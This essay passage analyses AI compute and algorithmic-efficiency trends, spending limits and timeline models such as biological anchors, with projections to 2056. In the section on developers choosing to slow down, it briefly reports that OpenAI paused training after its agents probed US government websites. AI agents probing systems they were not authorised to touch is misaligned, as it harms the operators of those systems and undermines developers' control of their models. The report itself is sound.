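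*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) dealt with part of the problem in a much larger dataset of 809 models. Its regression adjusts separately for each major developer, so a company whose methods are always better than average does not bias the result. Progress common to all developers came to 7.5× between the first period (late 2022 to autumn 2023) and the last (mid-2024 to early 2025), or about 3.5× a year between the periods' midpoints. The adjustment cannot remove the large differences between models from the same developer. After it, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency still matched those at the 10th with 41 times less compute. If a developer's more efficient models also tend to be its smaller ones, Whitfill's bias remains.

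The same data help explain why catch-up estimates are so high. The smallest amount of compute that any major developer used to reach a fixed, low score on MMLU-Pro, a demanding multiple-choice test, fell 50-fold in about two years, far more than the progress common to all developers. For the best models, however, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90 per cent of performance to compute. This share may be somewhat too high, because their data may overstate how much compute grew. They show the top model's compute rising almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about eight times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

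### Testing the inventions one at a time

Selection isn't a problem in an experiment, because the experimenter chooses how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to find out which inventions could add up to a 22,000× gain in efficiency. They started with a small modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an alternative, often an older one, in a procedure called ablation. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss.

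Most of the gains were small. A newer activation function (the formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input) gave a gain of 1.17×. Better encoding of each word's position gave 1.44×. Replacing a basic optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training) gave 1.67×. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from rescaling the signals inside the network at a different point. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5 per cent.

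These gains also overlap. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing an LSTM with a Transformer, gives a predicted improvement of 21.7×. When Gundlach and colleagues compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM directly, they found only 7.9×. They suggest that an old component works worse in a modern model than in the model it was designed for, so replacing components one at a time exaggerates each one's contribution.

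Some improvements were too hard to test at this size. Published estimates suggest gains of about 2× from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, up to 3× from better data, and about 1.6× from better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to 76×, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Gains that grow with scale

The explanation that Gundlach and colleagues propose is that the largest improvements are scale-dependent, so small experiments miss most of their effect. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of various sizes, the largest with 29 million parameters, and subtracted from each model's loss the 1.9 that they estimated no model could avoid. What remained fell in proportion to $C^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $C^{-0.089}$ for Transformers with an early design. Setting the two losses equal shows how much more compute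 an LSTM needs to match a Transformer trained with compute $C$:

$$\frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \propto C^{(0.089/0.067) - 1} \approx C^{0.33}.$$

The Transformer's advantage therefore roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. The many refinements to Transformers since 2017 have barely changed the exponent, which is 0.093 for the modern version.

The second scale-dependent improvement was the Chinchilla paper's correction of Kaplan's advice on balancing parameters and data. Developers who followed Kaplan's advice would have wasted little compute on small training runs, but more and more on larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from published scaling laws, and they acknowledge that nobody knows how many developers had followed Kaplan's advice.

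Extending the fitted curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as the level for notable models in 2023, gives

$$352 \times 3.7 \times 2.6 \approx 3{,}360,$$

with the small difference due to rounding. The factor of 352 is for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, 3.7 is for Chinchilla's correction and 2.6 is for everything else. On a logarithmic scale, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total. The yearly gain from 2012 to 2023 is 2.1×, compared with 2.5× if the 22,000× is spread over the same eleven years. At $10^{16}$ FLOP the total gain could be as little as 20×, which is less than Moore's law would deliver in a decade. Epoch and Forethought quote totals above 20,000×, but these come from an earlier version of the paper and apply to larger training runs.

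These are large conclusions to draw from very small experiments. The final runs took three days on eight V100 chips, and the LSTM runs stopped at around $10^{17}$ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the level where the 3,360× total applies. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 per cent up or down, keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in each case, so the finding that scale matters is better supported than the total. But all these calculations assume that the power laws continue unchanged. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings might make large LSTMs more competitive.

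Scale dependence could also be more widespread than the paper assumes. The paper treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a constant 2×, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two studies in which this gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7× at $10^{22}$ FLOP, and the other estimates 20× at only $10^{20}$ FLOP.

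The measured rate also depends on which old method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute. The models' efficiency rises 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at 2× relative to ordinary Transformers, which means no progress over time. A developer who already uses Transformers gains nothing from their growing lead over LSTMs. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* therefore argues that the standard estimate is largely an artefact of how it is measured. Its author guesses that, apart from the Transformer itself and the right settings for it, better learning algorithms have contributed less than 10× since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year.

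### Better data

Scale dependence can't explain everything, because capabilities kept improving in the year before Epoch's newsletter came out, even though Epoch reports that training compute grew little. Epoch considers better data a more likely explanation. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now select and process the text carefully, and add synthetic text aimed at the tasks they want a model to perform. They also spend heavily on data. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had reached revenue of more than \$1 billion by August 2025.

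Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the effects of better data and better training recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open model. The text ranged from pages linked on Reddit to a collection that a trained classifier had filtered for usefulness. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

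Together, however, the improvements amounted to only 1.57× a year, or 15× over the six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give $12 \times 3.7 \approx 44$. Gundlach and colleagues found the same kind of overlap between model components. Multiplying separately measured improvements will probably overstate the total rate.

The rate of 1.57× is also far below the standard estimate. Patel and Han attribute this partly to their small models, which may miss gains that appear only at scale. They still think model research mattered, because much of it made very large training runs possible. The gain from data may not carry over to large models either. Small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while a large one may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection. Forethought mentions a study in which filtering data helps at low compute but does harm when compute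 is high enough.

The cost of reproducing GPT-2 shows how these sources of progress can combine. Training it cost about \$43,000 in 2019. Nanochat, a recent project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches its performance on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for \$73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests a possible breakdown:

$$6 \times 5 \times 2.5 \times 8 = 600,$$

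for cheaper hardware, better learning algorithms, better use of the hardware and better data, respectively. The author has never trained a language model and offers this only as a plausibility check. If it is roughly right, learning algorithms improved by about 26 per cent a year, though the total cost halved every nine months.

Whether gains come from data or algorithms makes little difference to a forecast of the next few years, but it could matter a great deal over decades. Most of the collections that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Synthetic data might remove this limit, but their experiment did not test it.

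### If compute growth slows

Forecasters usually assume that efficiency would keep improving at its own pace if compute grew more slowly. If the gains are scale-dependent, this is wrong. Gundlach and colleagues take the compute of notable models to have grown 4.1× a year. With the exponent of 0.33 from their experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM then grows by about

$$4.1^{0.33} \approx 1.6$$

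times a year, even if nobody invents anything. If compute grew only 2× a year, this would fall to about 1.26×, and if compute stopped growing, the advantage would stop growing too. Using the earlier version of the paper, Forethought estimates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months at a constant $10^{18}$ FLOP, compared with every 7 months along the actual path of compute. Almost all of the slower progress would still have come from the one-time switch to Transformers.

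*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives an extreme theoretical example. Let $T$ be training compute and $A$ the quality of the algorithms. Capability rises in proportion to $A$, but only while $A$ is less than $T$. Beyond that point, capability stays at $T^2$ until developers have more compute. Real methods are unlikely to have such a sharp limit. Slower compute growth could also make new methods harder to find, since an idea that helps only in large training runs may look useless in a small test.

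Algorithmic efficiency could also improve faster than it has in the past. Forethought points out that larger training runs may make possible new kinds of improvement that nobody could have discovered at today's scale. And to the extent that past progress came from better data, a slowdown in compute need not hold it back as much. A forecaster who expects compute to grow more slowly should still lower the efficiency trend as well, but it's unclear from the evidence by how much.

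## Combining the trends into a thirty-year projection

Forecasters project training compute by multiplying a starting value by a growth factor for each year until the target date. The growth factors for future years, such as 2045, are unknown. Some forecasters assume the present rate will continue, while others lower it once spending reaches a ceiling. Others run thousands of simulations with different growth rates and slowdown dates.

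### Carrying the present rate forward

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) starts from a training run of $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP in 2026 and projects training compute to 2035 at three growth rates. A rate of 3.5× a year, fitted to twelve well-known models, gives about $2.4 \times 10^{31}$ FLOP. Epoch's older estimate of 4.2× gives five times as much. The third rate, 10× a year, gives $3 \times 10^{35}$ FLOP and is a test of what very ambitious building plans might allow, not a measured trend. Sharma points out that the 3.5× rate is fragile, because leaving out one unusually small model raises it towards 4.2×.

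Sharma then splits each projection into growth in energy use and growth in the computation obtained from each joule. If the energy used for training rises by a factor of 100 to 1,000 by 2035, the 3.5× rate needs roughly a hundredfold gain in efficiency. The 10× rate needs a gain of one-million-fold to ten-million-fold, which is near or beyond the thermodynamic limit for ordinary computers. Sharma considers the two slower projections feasible without unprecedented progress in efficiency. This seems optimistic even for the slower of the two. A hundredfold gain in nine years requires efficiency to grow 1.67× a year. Epoch AI found that the peak efficiency of AI chips grew 1.28× a year from 2010 to 2024, and nine years at that rate would give only a ninefold gain.

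### The trend of 2018

AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) records OpenAI's announcement in May 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.5 months since 2012. A later version of OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) gives 3.4 months. At either rate, compute grew about 11× a year, and the total increase was more than 300,000-fold. OpenAI expected cost to end the trend eventually, but thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon. The largest runs then used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware.

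Many people took the trend as a sign that very capable systems would arrive sooner than expected, but Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could easily support the opposite conclusion.

Two months after OpenAI's announcement, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford the trend. Compute was growing tenfold every 0.97 years, and the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run was therefore rising tenfold every

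$$\frac{1}{1/0.97 - 1/12} \approx 1.05 \quad\text{to}\quad \frac{1}{1/0.97 - 1/4} \approx 1.28\ \text{years}.$$

Carey's own figures are 1.1 to 1.4 years, because at one point he confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year. The error barely affects his conclusions. He estimated that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system with the largest run in OpenAI's data, had cost about \$10 million. He assumed that a company could spend at most \$20 billion on one experiment, about the research budget of Amazon or Google. For the US government he assumed \$200 billion, or 1 per cent of GDP, a share comparable to the cost of the Manhattan Project. On these assumptions, companies could keep up with the trend for 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government for 5 to 6. Specialised chips that made computation a thousand times cheaper might extend this to ten years. For the trend to continue after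 that, the economy would have to grow tenfold every year.

Carey presented these figures as upper bounds, and growth slowed much earlier. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is $10^{15}$ FLOP/s sustained for a day). GPT-3, released more than two and a half years later, used 3,640. The trend would have multiplied compute several hundred times in that period.

AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so the extrapolation looks better when compared with the fitted trend line. In *AI and Compute*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn and Musser (2022) judged that the trend had more or less continued up to GPT-3, although their line predicted 20,000 petaflop/s-days at that date. For the end of 2021 it predicted about a million, or $9 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which is more than four times Epoch's estimate for GPT-4,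 released in 2023. Extending the line to July 2025 gives roughly 900 times the estimated compute of Grok 4.

Lohn and Musser also estimated the cost of continuing the trend. At constant prices, a single model would cost more than the US GDP by June 2026. If the computation bought per dollar doubled every two years, this would be delayed only until May 2027. They concluded that the trend would end within two or three years, if it had not ended already.

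The arguments about cost were right that growth of 11× a year could not last, but they were less useful for predicting what would replace it. Carey suggested that Moore's law might become important again, and Lohn and Musser expected progress to rely more on algorithms and specialised applications. Growth instead slowed to 4–5× a year, which is still far faster than Moore's law.

### Growth in phases

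If a projection includes a ceiling on spending, developers raise their budgets quickly until they reach it, and afterwards compute grows mainly because chips get cheaper. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a think tank, used limits on cost and hardware to project training compute as far as 2042. It found that companies could reach about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s without government money. With better algorithms, this would be about a million times GPT-4's effective compute.

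In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov (2025) argues that rising costs will slow the growth of computing power. He compares the roughly 24,000 A100 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer chips planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. Over those four years, the computing speed of the largest training system rises about 160-fold, or 3.55× a year, and its cost rises about 2.35× a year. Abilene costs \$22–28 billion, so a system on this trend would cost \$140 billion in 2028 and \$770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the 2028 system borderline plausible and the 2030 system very unlikely unless AI has become enormously valuable by then.

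If spending levels off after 2028, growth falls to the rate at which price-performance improves, which Nesov puts at 1.4× a year. From 2022 to 2028, training compute would have risen by

$$3.55^6 \approx 2{,}000.$$

At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes more than 22 years, until about 2050.

Readers questioned the slower rate. One counted chips instead of dollars, and guessed that chip production would grow 1.3× a year and performance per unit of chip area 1.2×. Together these give 1.56× a year, which would bring the second 2,000-fold increase forward to about 2045. The reader admitted that the production figure might be too high after 2035. Readers also expected Nvidia's profit margins to shrink, but Nesov replied that removing them entirely would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

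Another comment was that AI progress might not look obviously slower until 2031 or 2032, because developers need time to learn how to use larger systems and algorithmic research slows only gradually when compute stops growing. Epoch AI adds that even if yearly spending on chips stayed constant, the total stock would keep growing for years, because new chips add to those already installed. These points make a sudden halt in progress around 2029 less likely, but they don't change the long-run rate much.

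### Simulating the date of the slowdown

In 2022, Epoch AI treated the end of the fast phase as uncertain. Training compute was doubling about every six months at the time, compared with about every 20 months before the deep learning era. Epoch assumed that growth would eventually return to the older rate. To estimate when, it repeated Carey's calculation in three scenarios:

| Price of computation falls tenfold every | Fast growth lasts until about | Weight |
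|---|---|---|
| 12 years | 2030 | 75% |
| 7 years | 2034 | 20% |
| 4 years | 2040 | 5% |

The weights are Epoch's best guesses. For each of 10,000 simulated futures, a program drew a date $R$ for the slowdown and re-estimated the two growth rates from a random resample of past models. It then blended the rates:

$$g(t) = g_{\text{fast}}^{\,w(t)}\; g_{\text{slow}}^{\,1-w(t)}, \qquad w(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(t-2022)^2}{2(R-2022)^2}\right).$$

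The weight $w$ starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0, so the slowdown is gradual. The simulations gave these figures for the largest training run:

| Year | Median (FLOP) | Range (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $8 \times 10^{25}$ | $2 \times 10^{25}$ to $1.4 \times 10^{26}$ |
| 2030 | $5 \times 10^{28}$ | $5 \times 10^{26}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| 2040 | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | $2 \times 10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{34}$ |
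| 2050 | $2 \times 10^{35}$ | $6 \times 10^{31}$ to $7 \times 10^{38}$ |
| 2060 | $1 \times 10^{38}$ | $2 \times 10^{34}$ to $3 \times 10^{42}$ |

Interpolating between the last two rows gives about $10^{37}$ FLOP in 2056, with a range from $2 \times 10^{33}$ to $10^{41}$.

Epoch calls these figures "projections, not predictions". They show what would happen if historical trends continued, and Epoch did not offer them as its best guess about the future. Its main reservation was that Moore's law might break down. If budgets then grew only as fast as the economy, compute would take much longer than 20 months to double.

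Grok 4's estimated $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP is about six times the median projected for 2025 and well above the top of the range. The simulation put too little weight on companies spending more than the trend implied.

Over the longer term, the projection looks too high, even by its own assumptions. A 20-month doubling time means growth of 1.5× a year, but the projection's median grows about 1.9× a year between 2040 and 2060 and is still growing 1.8× a year in the 2070s. Over twenty years, the difference between 1.5× and 1.9× compounds to a factor of about 100.

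### A starting point in 2030

Epoch AI later examined what could limit near-term growth instead of extending a trend in training compute. In 2024, it asked whether growth of 4× a year could physically continue until 2030, given four possible constraints: electricity, chip production, training data and the unavoidable delays within a training run. For each, it estimated what would be available by 2030 and the largest training run that this would allow. It assumed that one developer could obtain 10 to 40 per cent of the supply of chips and geographically distributed power, and that runs would last two to nine months.

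The analysis concluded that a training run of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, with electricity as the first limit. Such a run would exceed GPT-4's training compute by about the same factor as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. The analysis leaves open whether anyone will pay for it. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects that a training cluster on this scale would cost about \$200 billion.

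That report also defends extrapolation as a baseline. It recommends finding out what has caused recent growth and assuming that growth will continue unless there is an obvious reason it should not. This works reasonably well over five years, because many of the factories and power plants involved are already planned. It is much less helpful for 2050, because spending cannot keep outgrowing the economy, which is an obvious reason for the growth not to continue.

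A training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP by the end of this decade would be close to the trend. That is 400 times the estimate for Grok 4, and growth of 4× a year from July 2025 would reach it in late 2029. This projection may still be optimistic, since Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow as larger investments take longer to turn into working data centres.

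### A worked example to 2056

The following calculation illustrates how much the result for 2056 depends on the assumptions, and is not a forecast. Suppose somebody carries out a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030.

If training compute keeps growing 5× a year for the remaining 26 years, it reaches

$$2 \times 10^{29} \times 5^{26} \approx 3 \times 10^{47}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Nobody could pay for the 2056 run. If the 2030 cluster costs \$200 billion and price-performance improves 1.4× every year, the hardware for the 2056 run would cost about $5 \times 10^{25}$ dollars, hundreds of billions of times the world's annual economic output.

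Now suppose instead that spending grows 3% a year after 2030, roughly as fast as the world economy. Price-performance improves 1.4× a year for ten years, close to its recent rate. It then slows to 1.1× for sixteen years, as the gains from lower precision, specialised circuits and smaller profit margins run out. Training compute in 2056 is

$$2 \times 10^{29} \times 1.03^{26} \times 1.4^{10} \times 1.1^{16} \approx 6 \times 10^{31}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

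The three growth factors are about 2.2, 29 and 4.6, which multiply to 287. Compute would rise 10,000-fold between GPT-4's training and 2030, but less than 300-fold over the following 26 years.

This slower case is below the entire range of Epoch's 2022 simulation for 2056, and about 160,000 times below its median. It is closer to a projection based on Nesov's argument. If training compute grew 1.4× a year from his figure of $5 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for a 2028 training run, it would reach about $6 \times 10^{32}$ FLOP in 2056, ten times the slower case.

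Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Change to the slower case | FLOP in 2056 | Compared with the slower case |
|---|---|---|
| Spending stays flat after 2030 | $3 \times 10^{31}$ | about half |
| Spending grows 10% a year | $3 \times 10^{32}$ | 5.5 times |
| The 2030 run is ten times smaller | $6 \times 10^{30}$ | a tenth |
| Price-performance grows only 1.1× a year from 2030 | $5 \times 10^{30}$ | a eleventh |
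| Price-performance grows 1.4× a year until 2056 | $3 \times 10^{33}$ | 47 times |
| Compute grows 5× a year until 2035, then as in the slower case | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 500 times |
| Compute grows 5× a year until 2056 | $3 \times 10^{47}$ | $5 \times 10^{15}$ times |

Whether budgets grow at 3% a year or not at all has little effect on the projection compared with how long the rapid growth lasts. Five extra years of rapid growth would outweigh any plausible error in the starting point. To keep computing power growing 5× a year while price-performance improves 1.4× a year, spending would have to rise about 3.6× a year. Over five years, that would turn a \$200 billion cluster into one costing about \$116 trillion, roughly the annual output of the world economy today. Only an economic transformation could make this affordable, so a forecaster who expects 5× growth to last well into the 2030s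 is implicitly forecasting such a transformation.

If spending levels off around 2030, the result depends most on how quickly chips become more cost-effective in the 2040s and early 2050s. Improvement of 1.4× a year instead of 1.1× over the last sixteen years of the projection raises the result 47-fold, though neither rate is based on data from that period.

### Adding better algorithms

Take 2030 as the base year for effective compute, and suppose that algorithmic efficiency keeps to the standard estimate of about 3× a year however slowly compute grows. After 26 years the gain would be

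$$3^{26} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{12}.$$

In the slower case, effective compute would then reach about $1.5 \times 10^{44}$ FLOP, and nearly all of its growth after 2030 would come from more efficient algorithms.

The alternative is to tie algorithmic progress to growth in compute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) does this by comparing two past trends. While training compute grew 4.5× a year, algorithmic efficiency grew 3× a year, so each tenfold increase in compute came with an efficiency gain of

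$$3^{\,1/\log_{10} 4.5} \approx 5.4.$$

The paper expects training compute to grow another 10,000-fold before it runs into limits on power and other inputs. That is four tenfold increases, which bring an efficiency gain of about 835, rounded up to 1,000. In the slower case here, compute grows only 287-fold after 2030, or about 2.46 tenfold increases. The gain in efficiency is therefore

$$5.4^{2.46} \approx 60,$$

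and effective compute reaches about $4 \times 10^{33}$ FLOP.

The two methods give the same results for the past because both are based on the same two trends, but their results for 2056 differ by a factor of about 40 billion. Only one other assumption in this example makes a larger difference, which is whether the rapid growth of compute stops in 2030 or continues until 2056.

The higher figure is hard to believe, because an efficiency gain of $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ would allow a developer in 2056 to match the 2030 model with about $8 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, if the gain applied to small training runs as well as large ones. A single H100 at 30 per cent utilisation performs that many operations in under five minutes. The evidence on algorithms doesn't show that this is impossible, but the estimate of 3× a year comes from about a decade in which compute grew very quickly, and the projection extends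 it for another quarter of a century under quite different conditions.

The lower figure is also uncertain. The ratio of 5.4 shows only that the two trends rose together, and some of the algorithmic progress would probably have happened without more compute. Patel and Han used only small training runs and found gains of 1.57× a year from better data and recipes. If that rate lasted for 26 years, the gain would be about 120,000, far above 60 but far below $2.5 \times 10^{12}$. Gundlach and colleagues, however, measured an exponent of 0.33 for the Transformer's advantage over older networks, which implies a factor of only 6 or 7 for a 287-fold increase in compute.

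A forecaster should report physical compute and effective compute separately. Limits on spending rule out at least the most extreme projections of physical compute. Algorithmic efficiency has no comparable limit, and a small change in how it depends on compute can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

### Assuming that nobody chooses to slow down

All these projections estimate what developers could build or afford, and leave out the possibility that companies or governments decide to build less. Epoch AI lists tighter regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend before 2030, but its projection assumes neither happens.

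Developers have already stopped some training for safety reasons. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, and a longer hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Later that month, it paused training of its latest models after its agents probed US government websites (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

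Short pauses barely affect a thirty-year projection. When growth is 5× a year, a two-week pause lowers every later value by about 6 per cent. Even a pause of a year or two might have little lasting effect in the slower case, because chips would keep improving and developers could use the better ones when training resumed. A permanent limit on the size of training runs would have a lasting effect. If governments set a cap of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP in 2030 and enforced it, the largest legal run in 2056 would still be $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, however cheap computation had become.

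## From computing power to capability

Forecasters use two main methods to translate a projection of effective compute, such as $10^{34}$ FLOP, into a claim about what an AI system could do. Some estimate how much compute a given level of capability requires, then find the year in which their projection reaches that amount. Others measure how the abilities of existing models have risen with compute and extend the trend. The first method produced many of the best-known dates for advanced AI, although its estimates of the required compute are largely guesswork. The second uses real data, but only on abilities that somebody has managed to test.

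### Requirements taken from biology

The most influential estimate of the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI) comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. Transformative AI would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra estimated the computation needed with the methods of 2020, so her figures should be compared with effective compute that uses 2020 as the base year.

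In most of her scenarios, the requirement is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of FLOP the model performs per second of experience. $H$, the effective horizon length, is roughly how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model was an improvement. The last term is the number of stretches of experience of length $H$ that training needs, which rises with the parameter count $P$.

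Cotra's central estimate for the human brain is about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s. She allows the model ten times as much, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient, so $F$ is $10^{16}$. Assuming about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, similar to existing networks running at human speed, gives $3 \times 10^{14}$ parameters. Her biggest uncertainty is $H$. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback within about a second, whereas natural selection, which made humans such fast learners, had to wait a generation. She therefore considers three versions of the brain-sized network with different horizons, plus three other anchors:

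| Anchor | What determines the requirement | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 1,000 times the computation of a brain from birth to age 32 | $10^{27}$ |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 32 seconds | $10^{31}$ |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | $3 \times 10^{33}$ |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about 9 hours | $3 \times 10^{34}$ |
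| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after about a year | $10^{38}$ |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | $10^{41}$ |

The lifetime anchor starts from a billion seconds at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, or $10^{24}$ FLOP. Cotra multiplies this by 1,000, partly because models learn from far more data than people do. She estimates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text. For the evolution anchor, she assumes that the average ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm, that $10^{21}$ such animals were alive at any time, and that each performed $10^4$ FLOP/s for $10^{16}$ seconds.

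She then lowers the probability that transformative AI needs only a small amount of training compute. Training the StarCraft-playing system AlphaStar took about $10^{23}$ FLOP, and if that were enough for transformative AI, some company would probably have built it already. This raises the median for the lifetime anchor to $10^{28}$ FLOP. She gives the most weight to the three anchors based on brain-sized networks, and Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* notes that she reserves 10 per cent for the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

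Effective compute would cross the range of fourteen orders of magnitude in twelve years if training compute kept growing 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×. The feasible 2030 training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP, with ten years of efficiency gains at 3×, is equivalent to about $10^{34}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. That exceeds the lifetime, short-horizon and genome medians and is within a factor of three of the medium-horizon median. Even in the slower case above for 2056, with efficiency gains tied to compute, the total would reach about $2 \times 10^{38}$ FLOP and exceed every median except evolution's. Growth after 2030 therefore matters most to forecasters who think transformative AI needs very long-horizon training. If efficiency improved only 1.57× a year, as Patel and Han found for small models, the 2030 run would barely exceed the short-horizon median.

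### Cotra's dates and the superforecasters' inputs

Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithmic efficiency. This gave about a 15 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median date of about 2050, according to her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022). In 2022 she moved her own median to 2040.

The same year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in predicting world events. About 30 of them answered questions close to the inputs of Cotra's model, and Hadshar put their answers into that model in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The last column below adds recent measurements, mostly from Epoch AI.

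| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Recent measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | $3.8 \times 10^{18}$ in 2025 | $7 \times 10^{17}$ in 2024 | about $3 \times 10^{18}$ at the end of 2025 |
| Price of computation halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.7 years |
| Cost of the largest run | \$1 billion in 2025 | \$35 million in 2024 | \$61 million in 2023 |
| Spending on the largest run doubles every | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | about 7 months |
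| Compute needed for the same result halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years | 8.4 months |

The measured FLOP per dollar assumes that chips bought at the end of 2025 run for four years at 30 per cent of peak speed, and leaves out the cost of energy and other hardware. The questions also did not match exactly. For example, the superforecasters predicted retail chip prices, while Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get.

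With the superforecasters' median answers, the model's median date moves to about 2090. Their most aggressive answers give about 2065, and their most conservative give a date after 2100. Hadshar finds that spending growth makes the biggest difference. If spending on the largest run started at \$35 million and doubled every 8.4 years, it would reach only about \$300 million in 2050, a level that developers have probably passed already. The superforecasters might still be right that growth will be slow in later decades, but it would start from a much higher level.

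Even the 2090 date was much earlier than the superforecasters themselves expected. Cotra's model with their inputs gives a 35 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2070. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75 per cent chance, with transformative AI defined as world output growing more than 15 per cent in a year. They also gave a 3 per cent chance of growth that fast by 2100, which is inconsistent with their 2070 answer, because the chance by 2100 can't be lower than the chance by 2070.

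The worst input in Cotra's own forecast was algorithmic efficiency. She started from Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time and lengthened it because she thought general abilities would be harder to improve than performance on a narrow benchmark. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her implied growth of 3.6× a year in effective compute with Epoch's 10.7×. Most of the difference comes from algorithmic efficiency, which grows about 3× a year in Epoch's figures and 1.3× in hers. The post also cites John Crox, who put Epoch's growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

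This diagnosis is plausible but less certain than it sounds. The figure of 3× a year is disputed, and slower algorithmic progress could fit the same advances in AI if the requirement were lower than Cotra thought. Transformative AI hasn't arrived, so the recalculated date is still a forecast. Astral Codex Ten attributes a safer criticism to Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Cotra's model used single values instead of ranges for important growth rates, which made its range of dates too narrow. It gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the typical median forecast in early 2026.

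### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, rejected the approach altogether. He argued that the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power researchers have, how much they understand about building minds, and how much computing power is needed at that level of understanding. Forecasters can extrapolate the first, but they know very little about the other two. His main example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated the brain at $10^{13}$ operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010. Supercomputers reached that speed roughly on schedule, but human-level AI did not follow.

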